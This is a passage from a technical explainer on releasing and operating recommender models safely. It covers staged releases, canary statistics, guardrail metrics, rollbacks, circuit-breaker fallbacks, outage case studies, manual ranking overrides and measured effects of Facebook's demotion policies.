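| Offline tests | Nobody | Poor accuracy on past data, incompatible format | Software, or the engineer who reviews the results |
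| Shadow running | Nobody | Slow responses, missing inputs, odd scores | Software, or the engineer in charge of the release |
| Canary release | A small share of users, such as 1% | Crashes, empty pages, large falls in clicks | Software, or the engineer on call |
| A/B test | A larger random group, often for weeks | Moderate effects on behaviour | The product team, or a guardrail metric |
| Full release | Everyone | Faults that earlier stages missed | The engineer on call, by rolling back |

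Offline tests use past data, so they need few resources and affect no users. Software can check the data, the new model's accuracy, and whether the model is compatible with the program that will run it. Google reliability engineers report in O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* (about 2020) that many outages began when someone released a model of lower quality or in an incompatible format. Incompatible models caused so many incidents that Google built a compatibility check into its basic serving system.

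The same engineers recommend a golden set, a list of queries with expected answers written by people. Most users' pages have no single correct order, but staff can write test profiles for cases where they know what must not appear, such as a child's profile that should never receive horror films.

The tests themselves need maintenance. At one interviewee's company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week, and analysts collected similar examples for later tests. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, describes another team in which every engineer had a slightly different copy of the evaluation program. These differences made faults harder to trace, so the company started to standardise its tests.

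In shadow running, the new model scores copies of live requests while users still see the current model's choices. Engineers can compare the two models' speed, inputs and scores under real traffic, but they have to run both. *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes how Uber engineers noticed common patterns in how colleagues released models and built those patterns, including automatic shadowing, into the company's prediction service.

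A shadow model can't show whether people would like its recommendations. If the current model displays film A and the shadow model would have displayed film B, the subscriber's response to A gives no information about B. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* makes this point about every product with a feedback loop, and gives recommenders as the example. Engineers can still check the shadow model's predictions for films that both models would display, but the choice of model matters least for those films.

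A canary release first gives the new model a small share of real traffic. The Google engineers describe an outage in which someone changed the format of a service's input data without updating the model. The team had no canary step to test the new data, so users received less useful suggestions and clicked on fewer of them. A canary release also lets a team return to the old model quickly, because that model is still running.

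The A/B test measures how the new model changes people's behaviour, so it needs more users and more time than a canary. One interviewee's company fully released a model only if it produced a statistically significant rise in the share of people who subscribed. Another said the whole staged process could take several months, so the team tried to discard weak ideas early.

After full release, someone still has to confirm that the new model is in use. Several Google teams found that they had deployed a model without connecting it to the serving system. Engagement rose visibly after they corrected this and added a check.

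### What a canary can detect

Suppose a canary receives 100,000 impressions a day (an impression is one item shown to one user) and the current model's click rate is 5%. The operator compares the canary with an equally large group of users still on the current model. The sample size comes from the formula used earlier for prevalence, with the click rates of the current and new models as p₁ and p₂. An 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4% at the usual 5% significance level requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700 impressions in each group.

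| Click rate of the new model | Impressions needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6,700 | Under two hours |
| 4.5% | 28,000 | Seven hours |
| 4.9% | 740,000 | Just over a week |
| 4.95% | 3 million | A month |
| 4.98% | 19 million | Six months |

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of impressions needed. The last row shows a relative fall of 0.4%, about as large as the gain Netflix made from 60 days of improvements.

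These times can be shorter or longer in practice. If the canary receives 1% of the traffic and the operator compares it with the other 99%, the canary needs only about half as many impressions, because chance variation in the larger group is negligible. However, impressions shown to the same user are not independent. If each user sees 20 items and the same user's responses have a correlation of 0.05, the number of impressions needed nearly doubles. A two-hour canary also covers only part of the day, so it could miss a fault that affects evening viewers.

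Checking the results repeatedly causes more false alarms. An analyst who tests once at the 5% significance level stops 5% of harmless models. Testing at ten evenly spaced times and stopping at the first significant result raises that to about 19%. Operators who want to watch a canary release continuously need a stricter threshold at each check.

Canary releases detect breakage but miss harm that builds up slowly. If ten successive releases each lower the click rate by 0.2%, each will probably pass its canary test, but together they lower the rate by 2%. Other harms, such as a feedback loop that gradually narrows what people see, take longer to develop than any canary lasts. To detect these, an operator can keep a random group of users on an old version for months, as Netflix did in its 60-day experiment.

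### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, whatever else it improves. For example, a new model that raises viewing time by recommending more violent clips would pass a test of viewing time alone, but could fail a guardrail on how often people hide or report videos. Operators can also set guardrails for page loading time, cancelled subscriptions and the share of empty pages.

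A guardrail can also protect a particular group. One engineer in the interview study described a system that allocated resources to customers. At the start of the Covid pandemic, fixed rules reserved resources for hospitals. Such rules sometimes kept a change out of production even though it improved the overall figures.

Many guardrail tests are too weak to show that nothing got worse. In the example above, each group has 600,000 impressions after six days. Even if both have a click rate of exactly 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to +0.08 percentage points, so the new model may be losing as much as 1.6% of clicks. A better rule sets a tolerance, such as 0.05 points, and allows the release only if the whole interval lies above −0.05 points. A harmless model needs about 3 million impressions per group to have an 80% chance of passing, which again takes a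 month.

Adding guardrails blocks more good models, just as adding checks on features does. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model fails at least one 64% of the time. A guardrail on a rare harm also needs a labelled sample as large as the one needed to estimate the harm's prevalence, however much traffic the service has.

### Why a rollback is not a clean undo

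Practice makes rollbacks faster. After outages caused by bad models, Google's teams wrote and rehearsed rollback procedures, and engineers in later incidents could contain a bad release within an hour. In another outage, newer models were incompatible with an older version of the serving program, which also slowed the rollback. Google's engineers therefore advise teams to test rollbacks regularly and to check compatibility before both releases and rollbacks.

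Even after a fast rollback, the log still contains clicks on pages the faulty model produced. If that model served everyone for two days and the company trains on the last 30 days of logs, those pages will supply about 7% of the next model's training examples. If every log entry includes the model's version number, engineers can leave those examples out, but they lose two days of evidence about new titles.

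Users' histories also change. Correcting Instagram's ranking in February 2025, for example, would not by itself have removed the followers that gore pages had gained. If the recommender uses the accounts a person follows as a feature, the restored model will treat follows that resulted from the fault as evidence of that person's taste.

After a rollback, the inputs may no longer suit the old model. If engineers switched video lengths from seconds to minutes when they released the new model, the old model would treat a 90-minute film as a 90-second clip. Staff may also have adjusted score thresholds to suit the new model. To keep a rollback possible, the company has to preserve the old features and settings along with the old model.

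The old model may also be stale. If staff notice a fault after three weeks, the last good version is at least three weeks old and has not been trained on data about titles added since. A company can avoid this by continuing to retrain the old design alongside the new one, though this takes more computation. Uber's engineers found that keeping a large number of models slowed restarts and that many older models received no traffic, so they introduced automatic retirement. Such a system needs to exempt the version that staff would roll back to.

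Rolling back a model doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. According to Facebook's internal documents, the fault behind its 2021–22 ranking failure had existed since 2019, so restoring the software from the month before the surge would not have removed it. A rollback also doesn't help if the problem is in live data that both models use.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback study

Retraining can be the right response to drift, but not to corrupted data. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed an automatic system that chooses between retraining, alerting a person, rolling back and continuing unchanged. It moves between five states:

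| State | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The current model answers every request | A retrain |
| First canary | The new model answers 20% of requests | 300 cases with known outcomes, or a rollback |
| Second canary | The new model answers every request and the old one runs in shadow | 600 cases with known outcomes, or a rollback |
| Soft hold | The old model serves after the new one performed badly | A timer, or a severe loss of accuracy |
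| Hard hold | The old model serves after the data became corrupted | 200 clean cases in a row, or a longer timer |

The system retrains the model only if a drift detector has flagged drift, at least 70% of the training cases have known outcomes, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. During a canary release, it rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted data.

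The researchers scored each policy with one formula:

utility = correct predictions − (retrains × cost of a retrain) − (alerts × cost of an alert) − (rollbacks × cost of a rollback)

They measured costs in wrong predictions, and assumed that an alert costs 5% as much as a retrain and a rollback 20% as much. For example, suppose a policy makes 80,000 correct predictions with 10 retrains, 20 alerts and 5 rollbacks. If a retrain costs as much as one wrong prediction, the total cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the utility is 80,000 − 12 = 79,988. If a retrain costs as much as 100 wrong predictions, the total cost is 1,200 and the utility is 78,800.

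The test used 13 data streams, in which cases arrive in order and the correct answers follow after a delay. Eight were unaltered real streams, including electricity, weather, flight and insect-sensor data, and five were real streams with an artificial fault or change added. The six baselines were doing nothing, only sending alerts, retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever the detector raised a flag, doing the same with a canary added, and retraining only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

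The full system did not generally beat the simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that it would. When a retrain carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the highest or joint-highest average utility on every stream among the policies that ignored penalties. The full system beat both of them and doing nothing on only four streams, each within a limited range of higher retraining penalties. The lowest of these ranges began at a penalty equal to that of about 41 wrong predictions.

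Removing the canary raised the full system's utility on 11 of the 13 streams at the low price, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on one. It also removed rollbacks, which the system can perform only during a canary. The canary stages used 3,700 of the roughly 6,400 cases that one full update required, and they rejected many models that would have helped. The final test also favoured the old model. A new model of equal accuracy would pass it only about 16% of the time.

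The result depends on how bad a retrain is considered to be relative to a wrong prediction. On the forest-cover stream, the version without a canary gained about 14,000 more units of utility than the version with one, but retrained 99 times instead of 61. Counting only the retrains, its advantage would disappear if each one were considered as bad as about 370 wrong predictions.

Rollbacks did not stop the losses they were meant to prevent. One stream of about 539,000 cases contained subtle data corruption. The system rolled back a poor model in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, but it still finished about 26,000 units behind detector-triggered retraining. On the five streams with artificial changes, however, it retrained only one eighth to one third as often as the detector-triggered policy before the change occurred.

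These experiments provide little evidence against canaries in live recommenders. They used generic prediction tasks with a simulated canary, and each case had one correct answer whichever model was serving. A live recommender only collects data on how people respond to the items it displays, so an operator can't score two models on the same impressions in this way. The formula also weights every wrong prediction equally and has no separate term for harm to users, so recommending a video of a killing would count the same as recommending a dull comedy.

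Whether a canary is worthwhile for a recommender depends partly on how much harm a bad release would do. Suppose the canary's 100,000 daily impressions are 1% of a service's traffic, and a good new model would gain 2,000 clicks a day. Delaying that model for a two-hour canary loses about 170 clicks. A bad model that lowers the click rate from 5% to 4% loses about 8,300 clicks in two hours if it is released to everyone, but only 83 if it is limited to the canary. On clicks alone, the canary is worthwhile if more than about one release in 50 is this bad. If bad releases can also expose people to violent content, the canary is worthwhile even when such releases are much rarer.

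### Engineers on call and automatic stops

Six of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described on-call rotations, in which one person is responsible for a model for a week or two. That person opens a ticket for each complaint or failure and writes a report at the end of the shift on what went wrong and how staff fixed it. Some companies also set a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier, and treat any result below it as a failure.

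Most alerts don't lead to action. One engineer estimated that 90% need no immediate response, and remembered only one in several years that had required getting up at night. At another company, new staff panicked during their first two on-call rotations, so newcomers now start by accompanying someone experienced. Feedback on live predictions can also arrive too late to help, and one interviewee always waited at least two weeks for it.

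When something breaks, engineers often add a rule instead of retraining. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president because it has many spellings. Correcting the training data would have taken too long, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Such rules accumulate, and another interviewee thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved. Five interviewees also kept an older or simpler model ready as a replacement.

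Although retraining was often automatic, engineers at these companies reviewed the results before moving a model to the next stage. This becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Uber's central platform runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month, according to the company's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. Not every job leads to a release, but reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 110 hours of staff time a day.

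An automatic stop is better than a human decision when the fault is clear and stopping does little harm. A canary that crashes or returns empty pages meets both conditions, since stopping it returns its users to the model everyone else has. Speed matters more after full release. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to respond to a one-point fall in the click rate, the service in the example loses about 2,100 clicks, compared with 21 during the canary. Google engineers writing for O'Reilly consider relying on a person to roll back a poor model suboptimal.

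Automatic rollback is riskier when the old model has serious faults. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that it can silently restore a model whose known defects were the reason for retraining, and advise keeping a person involved in high-stakes uses such as credit and healthcare. The same problem arises in a recommender if the new model corrected a safety fault but lowered engagement, because software that monitors only engagement would restore the old model and its fault. A person also has to decide whether to roll back when guardrails conflict, or when a news event may explain the change in metrics.

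Software can stop a release and leave a person to decide whether to restart it. A mistaken stop usually keeps a slightly older model in use for a few more hours, whereas a mistaken restart exposes users to the same fault again. If the service retrains every night, training has to stop too. Otherwise the next scheduled model may learn from logged data from the faulty pages and replace the restored model before anyone has cleaned the log.

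## Fallbacks when the recommender fails

Rolling back a model takes time, and a subscriber who opens the app in the meantime still needs a page. A rollback also doesn't help when the servers that run the model have crashed or can't reach users' viewing histories. Operators therefore prepare fallbacks, which are simpler responses that software serves when the normal recommendation doesn't arrive.

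### The order of substitutes

Every film on Netflix's homepage needs a picture, even when the system that personalises the artwork fails to respond. Software can then try a series of substitutes, each less personal than the last but dependent on fewer other systems. Netflix described its general approach to fallbacks in 2012, before it personalised artwork, so this table illustrates the method and is not a record of Netflix's settings.

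| Substitute | Picture for a film | Row of films | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | The old model's choice for this subscriber | The old model's ranking | Current features and a working model server |
| Cached personal result | The picture this subscriber saw last time | Yesterday's row | A store with an entry for every subscriber |
| Popular with everyone | The picture most people click on | The most watched films in the country | One list per country |
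| Fixed default | The standard poster | A list chosen by staff | A file on the server or in the app |
| Empty | The title in plain text | No row | Nothing |

In *Fault Tolerance in a High Volume, Distributed System*, Netflix engineer Ben Christensen ranked the company's fallbacks by their effect on users. Cached data came first, even if it was out of date, then default values in place of personal ones, then an empty response that the app could ignore. His list doesn't include an older model, which is the best substitute when only the new model is faulty. However, an older model usually needs the same features and servers as the new one, so the two often fail together.

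Storage explains much of the difference between a personal cache and a popular list. Suppose a service with 300 million subscribers saves a page of 200 items for each, at 8 bytes per item. The pages take up 480 gigabytes, so the company will probably keep them on separate machines, which a network fault can cut off. Popular lists of 200 items for each of 200 countries take up 320 kilobytes, which every server can hold in memory.

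Software can also try several substitutes in sequence. In Spring's *Circuit Breaker*, a guide for programmers, a failed call leads to a second call, which falls back to fixed data if it also fails. Each attempt adds to the wait. If the software allows 300 milliseconds for the normal recommendation, 300 for the old model and 100 for the cache, and all three time out, the subscriber waits 700 milliseconds before the popular list appears.

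### Thirty reliable services

In 2012, a request from a Netflix device went to a central program that gathered data from dozens of other systems. Christensen (2012), in *Performance and Fault Tolerance for the Netflix API*, calculated what would happen if 30 of them each worked 99.99% of the time and a request needed them all:

0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.997

About 0.3% of requests would fail, which is 3 million of the billion requests Netflix received each day, or the equivalent of more than two hours of failure a month. The calculation assumes that the services fail independently and that a request makes many more calls than the average of about six. A request that needs six such services would fail 0.06% of the time, equivalent to 26 minutes a month. Christensen added that reality was generally worse than the calculation.

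Fallbacks reduce the number of services a request depends on. If 25 of the 30 services have a substitute that never fails, a request depends only on the other five, and the equivalent downtime falls to about 22 minutes a month. Personalisation is a natural candidate for a fallback. Dice's *Netflix Gives Data Center Tools to Fail* (2012) reported that Netflix had decided to give up personalisation, if necessary, to keep streaming.

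A slow service can do more damage than one that has stopped. While the central program waits for an answer, the request occupies a thread, a worker that handles one task at a time. If 30 requests a second each take 40 milliseconds, about one thread is busy on average (30 × 0.04 = 1.2). If each takes ten seconds, 300 are busy. The server soon runs out of threads and can't answer any requests, including those that don't need the slow service. Christensen gives an example in which the median response time rose from under 100 milliseconds to over 1,000 and the server rejected more than 80% of requests.

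### The circuit breaker, step by step

Netflix limited this damage with a circuit breaker, software that stops calling a service once too many calls have failed. Like the electrical device, it interrupts the flow when it opens. Christensen's account gives the following sequence for each call:

1. The software checks whether the circuit is open. If it is, the user gets the fallback and the software doesn't call the service.
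2. If the circuit is closed, the software looks for a free thread. Most services have an isolated thread pool, typically of 5 to 20 threads, so a slow one can exhaust only its own. If the pool and its short queue are full, the user gets the fallback.
3. The thread calls the service and a timer starts. If the time runs out, the user gets the fallback and the software discards any late answer.
4. If the service returns an error, the user gets the fallback. Any other response counts as a success.
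5. The software records the outcome. If the share of failures passes a threshold, such as 50% in ten seconds, the circuit opens.
6. After a pause, the software checks the service's health and closes the circuit if the check succeeds. In the version that eBay's *Application Resiliency Using Netflix Hystrix* describes, it sends one real request at regular intervals as the test.

Suppose an artwork service receives 30 requests a second from one server and normally answers in 40 milliseconds. As in one of Christensen's examples, the pool has ten threads and the timeout is 300 milliseconds. If the service stops answering, each call occupies a thread for 0.3 seconds, so about nine of the ten are busy. Subscribers get the standard poster after that delay. Five seconds after the service stops answering, the ten-second record contains 150 successes and 150 failures, and the circuit opens. The poster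 then appears immediately, and the artwork service receives only test requests until it recovers.

A failing service may need this break from traffic to recover. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are already down and the few that restart are immediately overloaded. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

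The circuit also stays closed when the failure rate is below the threshold. If it is set to open at 50% and 40% of calls keep failing, users whose calls fail still get the fallback, but many of them wait for the timeout every time.

Netflix released this software as a free library called Hystrix. It no longer publishes new versions but still uses Hystrix in existing applications. For new projects, Netflix recommends alternatives such as resilience4j, which Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, calls the default choice for Java programs. Netflix itself has moved towards limits that adapt to a service's performance, instead of thresholds that engineers set in advance. The 2012 settings are therefore historical, but Netflix says the ideas behind them remain valuable.

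### The YouTube outage of 17 February 2026

Videos disappeared from YouTube's homepage around the world at about 4:45 pm Pacific time on 17 February 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *YouTube recommendation glitch disrupts users worldwide before services restored* (2026). The homepage had largely returned by 6:05 pm, but the suggestions beside videos and the Shorts feed remained blank or slow for many users. YouTube announced a full recovery at about 7:40 pm. The article gives the duration as roughly two hours, but the times it reports span nearly three.

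YouTube said a problem with its recommendations system had kept videos from appearing on the homepage, in the app, and on YouTube Music and YouTube Kids. During the worst of the outage, visitors to the homepage saw a message inviting them to come back later, according to RNZ's *Major outage on YouTube website* (2026).

US reports of YouTube problems peaked at more than 320,000 on Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints, according to the Reuters report *YouTube restores service after brief streaming disruption* (Arámburo and Nair, 2026). Bloomberg's *YouTube fixes outage after 350,000 users reported problems* (2026) gives a higher total. The number of people affected could be far larger, because users submit these reports themselves and YouTube has more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

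Many videos remained available. The Tech Portal reports that direct links and channel pages still worked, and FOX 13's *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026) says some users reached videos through their subscriptions. These routes did not replace the missing homepage, because users had to think of them on their own.

Neither YouTube nor its owner, Google, has published the underlying cause of the failure or the design of YouTube's fallbacks. TechRadar's *YouTube was down* (2026) followed the company's statements through to its "final update", but the most specific explanation it quotes is the problem with recommendations. The reports show only that no substitute list reached the affected users. YouTube may have had a fallback that also failed, one that never started, or none for this kind of fault.

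### Fallbacks that cause a larger outage

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by an Amazon engineer, describes how a fallback turned a small fault into a worldwide outage at Amazon. Around 2001, Amazon's website began showing how quickly each product could ship. Each web server kept a cache of shipping speeds and queried the main supply chain database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The combined queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses, since they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

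A small test would not have found this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 web servers each look up 1,000 shipping speeds a second, and their caches answer 95% of these queries. The database receives the other 5,000 queries a second and can handle 10,000. If one cache fails, the database receives 5,950, which it can handle. If six fail, it receives 10,700 and is overloaded, and if all of them fail, it receives 100,000.

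A recommender can become overloaded if every request the new model fails to answer goes to an older, slower one. Retries also add load. In Google's example, a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. If the callers retry a second later, the service receives 10,200 requests, then 10,300, and the load keeps growing and may crash it.

AWS says that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. It prefers to make the main system more reliable or to send data to each server before it is needed, so that answering a request involves fewer steps. This is a strong reason to avoid fallbacks that depend on a shared database, but a much weaker reason to avoid a list of popular items already in each server's memory. Christensen made a similar distinction at Netflix, where fallbacks were not supposed to call other systems over the network. Netflix also limited how many threads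 a fallback could occupy, in case an engineer broke this rule. But Christensen's list of fallback options included remote caches, so a remote cache of personalised recommendations needs its own timeout and circuit breaker.

### Fallbacks that show the wrong things

A list of popular items can be unsafe even if it loads correctly. A list prepared at noon may still contain a video that moderators removed at one o'clock, or a film whose licence has since expired. The fault that made the fallback necessary can also make items popular. During Instagram's failure in February 2025, gore videos went viral, so a list of that day's most viewed videos might have included them. Operators can reduce these risks by allowing only reviewed items on the list and checking it against current removals before serving it.

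Fallbacks may also bypass a user's restrictions. The normal page passes through filters for age, country and blocked accounts, but a substitute that skips the re-ranking stage may skip those filters too. A child's profile could then show the films most popular with adults. To prevent this, a company can prepare a separate list for each country and age rating. With 200 countries and five ratings, the 1,000 lists in the earlier example would take up 1.6 megabytes, small enough for every server's memory. Individual choices, such as blocked accounts, need a separate filter because the company can't prepare a list for every combination.

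If the account service has failed, the restrictions may be unavailable. The safest default is then the strictest list. If no suitable list exists, an empty row is better than an unfiltered one, so the usual order of substitutes doesn't apply to a children's service.

Fallback pages enter the training data, just as a faulty model's pages do. If a popular list replaces personal recommendations for two hours, those pages supply about 0.3% of a 30-day log. If the model is updated daily on only the latest day's data, they could supply 8%, or more if the fault came in the evening. Items on the list collect extra clicks because everyone sees them, which strengthens the feedback loop in favour of popular items. If the fallback is an outdated personal page, it may offer a series that the subscriber finished last night. The subscriber will ignore the series, and the next model may wrongly learn that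 they disliked it.

Log entries should identify any fallback used, as well as the model version, so that engineers can exclude fallback entries from training or give them less weight. These entries may still be useful, since a list of popular items shows the same things to people with different tastes, and engineers can compare their responses.

A successful fallback can also hide the original fault, because pages still load without errors. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that showing Netflix users a list of popular titles instead of a personalised one would lower engagement by 12%. At that rate, a service that returned the popular list for 20% of requests would lose 2.4% of its engagement. Google advises operators to raise an alarm when too many servers are returning simplified results.

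### Failure injection

Many of these problems stay hidden because fallbacks run so rarely. AWS points out that a fallback may go unused for months or years, and the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works by the time it is needed. Untested emergency measures can also make an outage worse. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when engineers tried a risky method of reducing the load. It didn't fix the outage and caused cascading failures. Google has since tested its recovery methods more.

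Failure injection means causing a fault on purpose to test the safeguards. In one Netflix test, engineers deliberately slowed some of the services behind the homepage. The circuits for those services opened and fallbacks appeared, while the other services continued normally. Christensen reports that nobody lost access to Netflix on any device, and that everything recovered within seconds when the test ended. In graphs from such a test, one service's median response time rose from about 30 milliseconds to more than 10,000. These results are good evidence that the design could contain the effects of slow services, but Christensen doesn't say how much worse the pages were.

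For a recommender, a thorough test has to examine what is on the page as well as whether it loads:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The recommender returns errors | The circuit opens and a substitute appears |
| Responses take ten seconds | Timeouts work and the rest of the page loads |
| The personal cache fails too | The popular list appears and no other system is overloaded |
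| The user's age rating is unavailable | The strictest list appears |
| The recommender quickly returns an unsuitable list | A check on the contents rejects it |

Engineers would normally widen such a test in stages, like a model release, and keep a way to stop it immediately. Tests can only cover faults that someone has thought of, and these need to include many machines failing together, because a single failed cache would not have caused Amazon's outage.

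AWS recommends running the recommender and its fallback continuously and sometimes choosing at random which answer to use. If a recommender sent 0.1% of requests to a list of popular items that lowers engagement by 12%, total engagement would fall by only 0.012%. The company would learn every day whether the list still works and how users respond to it, but it would still need a load test to check that the system can cope when every request needs the list. Google suggests running a few servers close to overload to check that simplified results appear when they should.

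### Prompt answers that are wrong

A circuit breaker reacts to errors and delays. In Christensen's sequence, any response that arrives without an error counts as a success, even if it is empty. Suppose a corrupted feature makes a ranking model recommend the same ten unsuitable films to everyone. The model still returns results in 40 milliseconds, every call counts as a success, and the circuit stays closed. In Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22 and Instagram's in 2025, the fault was also in the content, and the feeds kept supplying posts and videos.

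Software can turn some bad answers into errors that a circuit breaker can count. For example, it might reject a list that has fewer than 20 films, repeats a title, or includes anything above the profile's age rating. The check should protect each request separately, because a breaker that opens at a 50% error rate won't open when only 1% of children's pages contain a forbidden film. The check can still replace each of those pages.

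A poor ranking of permitted films passes every such check. When monitoring reveals one, staff have to decide whether a fallback would be better. If a faulty model has lowered engagement by 2%, returning to an older model is better than switching to a popular list that lowers it by 12%. If the model is recommending videos of killings, however, a reviewed popular list may be the right choice despite the lost engagement, and staff need a way to switch to it by hand while the circuit breaker is still closed.

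## Manual control of rankings by staff

Replacing the whole recommender with a reviewed list is drastic when the problem is a single video, account or topic. Staff usually want to change how that one thing ranks and leave the rest of the page to the model. They can do this with several kinds of manual override, which differ in how much of the ranking they leave to the model and in how they fail.

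### Six kinds of override

In the earlier three-post feed, B scored 0.34, A 0.20 and C 0.17, so the user saw B, then A, then C. Staff could change the feed in these ways:

| Override | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Remove B | A, C |
| Pin | Fix C in first place | C, B, A |
| Multiply the score | Multiply B's score by 0.4 | A, C, B |
| Guarantee views | Show C first until it has 10,000 views | C, B, A at first, then B, A, C |
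| Limit the candidates | Exclude accounts less than a week old, including B's | A, C |
| Choose the pool | Editors approve A and C, and the model orders them | A, C |

Three of these overrides produce the same page for the user but affect new posts differently. If staff block B, someone can upload a copy and it may appear at once. A limit on candidates also excludes posts that nobody has seen yet. If editors choose the pool, nothing new appears until they approve it.

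Staff can test a block or a pin like any other rule, but the effect of a multiplier depends on the scores of the competing posts. A multiplier of 0.4 puts B last here, but B would stay first with any multiplier above about 0.59 (0.20 / 0.34) and come second with one between 0.5 and 0.59. If the other posts scored 0.10 and 0.08, B would come first even with its score cut to 0.136.

Staff can't tell from the multiplier alone how many views a post will lose, because the loss also depends on the scores of other posts. Suppose every user sees the first post, half also see the second and a quarter see the third. A multiplier of 0.4 might move the first post to third place and cut its views by 75%. A multiplier of 0.55 might move it to second and cut them by 50%, and one of 0.7 might leave it in first place with no loss. A multiplier below 1 can even promote a post if its score is negative, which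 can happen when the formula subtracts points for predictions such as the chance that a user will report the post. Multiplying a score of −0.10 by 0.4 raises it to −0.04.

If the software fails to apply the multiplier, B keeps its 0.34 and the user sees B, A, C again. The page loads normally and no error appears, but B gets four times as many views as staff intended. The failure can happen when another program stops supplying the list of accounts due for demotion, or when a new version of the ranking code skips the multiplication. Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22 also left posts without their intended demotion.

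Staff can promote a video by raising its score or by guaranteeing it a number of views. If they only raise the score and viewers skip the video, the model will predict less interest and the video will fall in the ranking again. With a guarantee, the system keeps showing the video until it reaches the target, however people respond.

### Measured effects of demotion on Facebook

Demotion suits posts that a company allows but does not want to spread. Facebook launched its fact-checking programme in late 2016 and penalised pages that repeatedly shared false posts. In 2020, a Facebook employee told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could reduce the distribution of an account's content. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced extended penalties for individual accounts and a warning for users about to like a page that had repeatedly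 shared false posts.

Outside researchers had to estimate both when a penalty applied and how much difference it made. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, added up likes, shares and comments because they had no access to views. For most of their samples, they compared an account's average engagement per post during periods when it should have been under a penalty with its average at other times. For groups that had announced a penalty, they compared the 30 days before and after. An earlier paper by Théro and Vincent had covered pages, which are a publisher's public channels, and groups, where members hold discussions. The two papers' results were:

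| Target | Period | Change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2019–20 | About −50%, temporarily |
| Groups | 2019–20 | No such fall |
| 81 groups that announced a penalty | 2021 | −16% |
| 138 other groups that repeatedly shared false links | 2021 | −31% |
| 275 websites | 2019–21 | −41% |
| 168 other websites | 2020–21 | −47% |

The figure for pages is approximate. Pieuvre, a French-language news site in Canada, reports 43% or 62%, depending on the data set. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *How Science Feedback tackles online misinformation*, a summary of a talk by Vincent, gives about 40%.

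Facebook announced in September 2020 that the rule would cover groups, but it seems to have begun enforcing it widely only in February 2021. Vincent and colleagues inferred the February date from 100 posts in which group administrators shared the notice of their penalty. Groups that shared false links in 2019–20, before this wide enforcement, did not show the fall in engagement that pages did, which suggests that the penalty, rather than the sharing of false links, reduced engagement with pages.

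This is still weaker evidence than an experiment in which Facebook penalised accounts at random. Vincent and colleagues had incomplete fact-checking data, so they sometimes misjudged when an account was under a penalty. If 30% of the days they counted as penalised were ordinary days, a true fall of 50% would appear as 35%. They therefore expect their figures to be too low.

Another bias could make the figures too high. A false post may get a strike because it went viral, and engagement would then return to normal even without a demotion. The researchers checked for a seasonal dip by shuffling the penalty dates among the 81 groups, and the fall in engagement shrank to 0.4%. A dip common to all the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the test doesn't rule out a return to normal after a viral post. The 81 groups had also chosen to complain publicly, so they may not be typical.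 Vincent heads Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that supplied some of the data and has Facebook as a customer.

A lower score for each post did not reduce the accounts' total influence for long. The penalised groups' total engagement showed no trend during 2021. Their administrators posted slightly less after the notice, but the typical share of links to low-credibility sites stayed at about 10%. In a separate drop in June 2020, groups' engagement per post had fallen by about half, but they had also doubled their number of posts since early 2019, which would leave total engagement roughly unchanged. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Facebook's policy appeared to contain the growth of misinformation from repeat offenders rather than reduce it.

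Administrators could also escape the penalty by deleting a false post, which cancelled the strike. Vincent and colleagues suggest counting a deleted post as half a strike and looking at behaviour over periods longer than 90 days.

Meta later demoted news as a category. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations. Reactions to the posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations did not post less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 other pages, including those of Walmart and Netflix, rose by 78%. Relative to those pages, reactions to news fell by about 88% (1 − 0.22/1.78).

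This comparison makes it unlikely that people were just reacting less to everything on Facebook. However, demoting news frees positions in the feed for other posts. If pages like Walmart's gained some of those positions, the demotion also caused part of their rise, and comparing the two groups overstates the loss to news. Talaga and colleagues also counted 399 policy announcements between 2016 and 2025, so no single rule explains the whole change.

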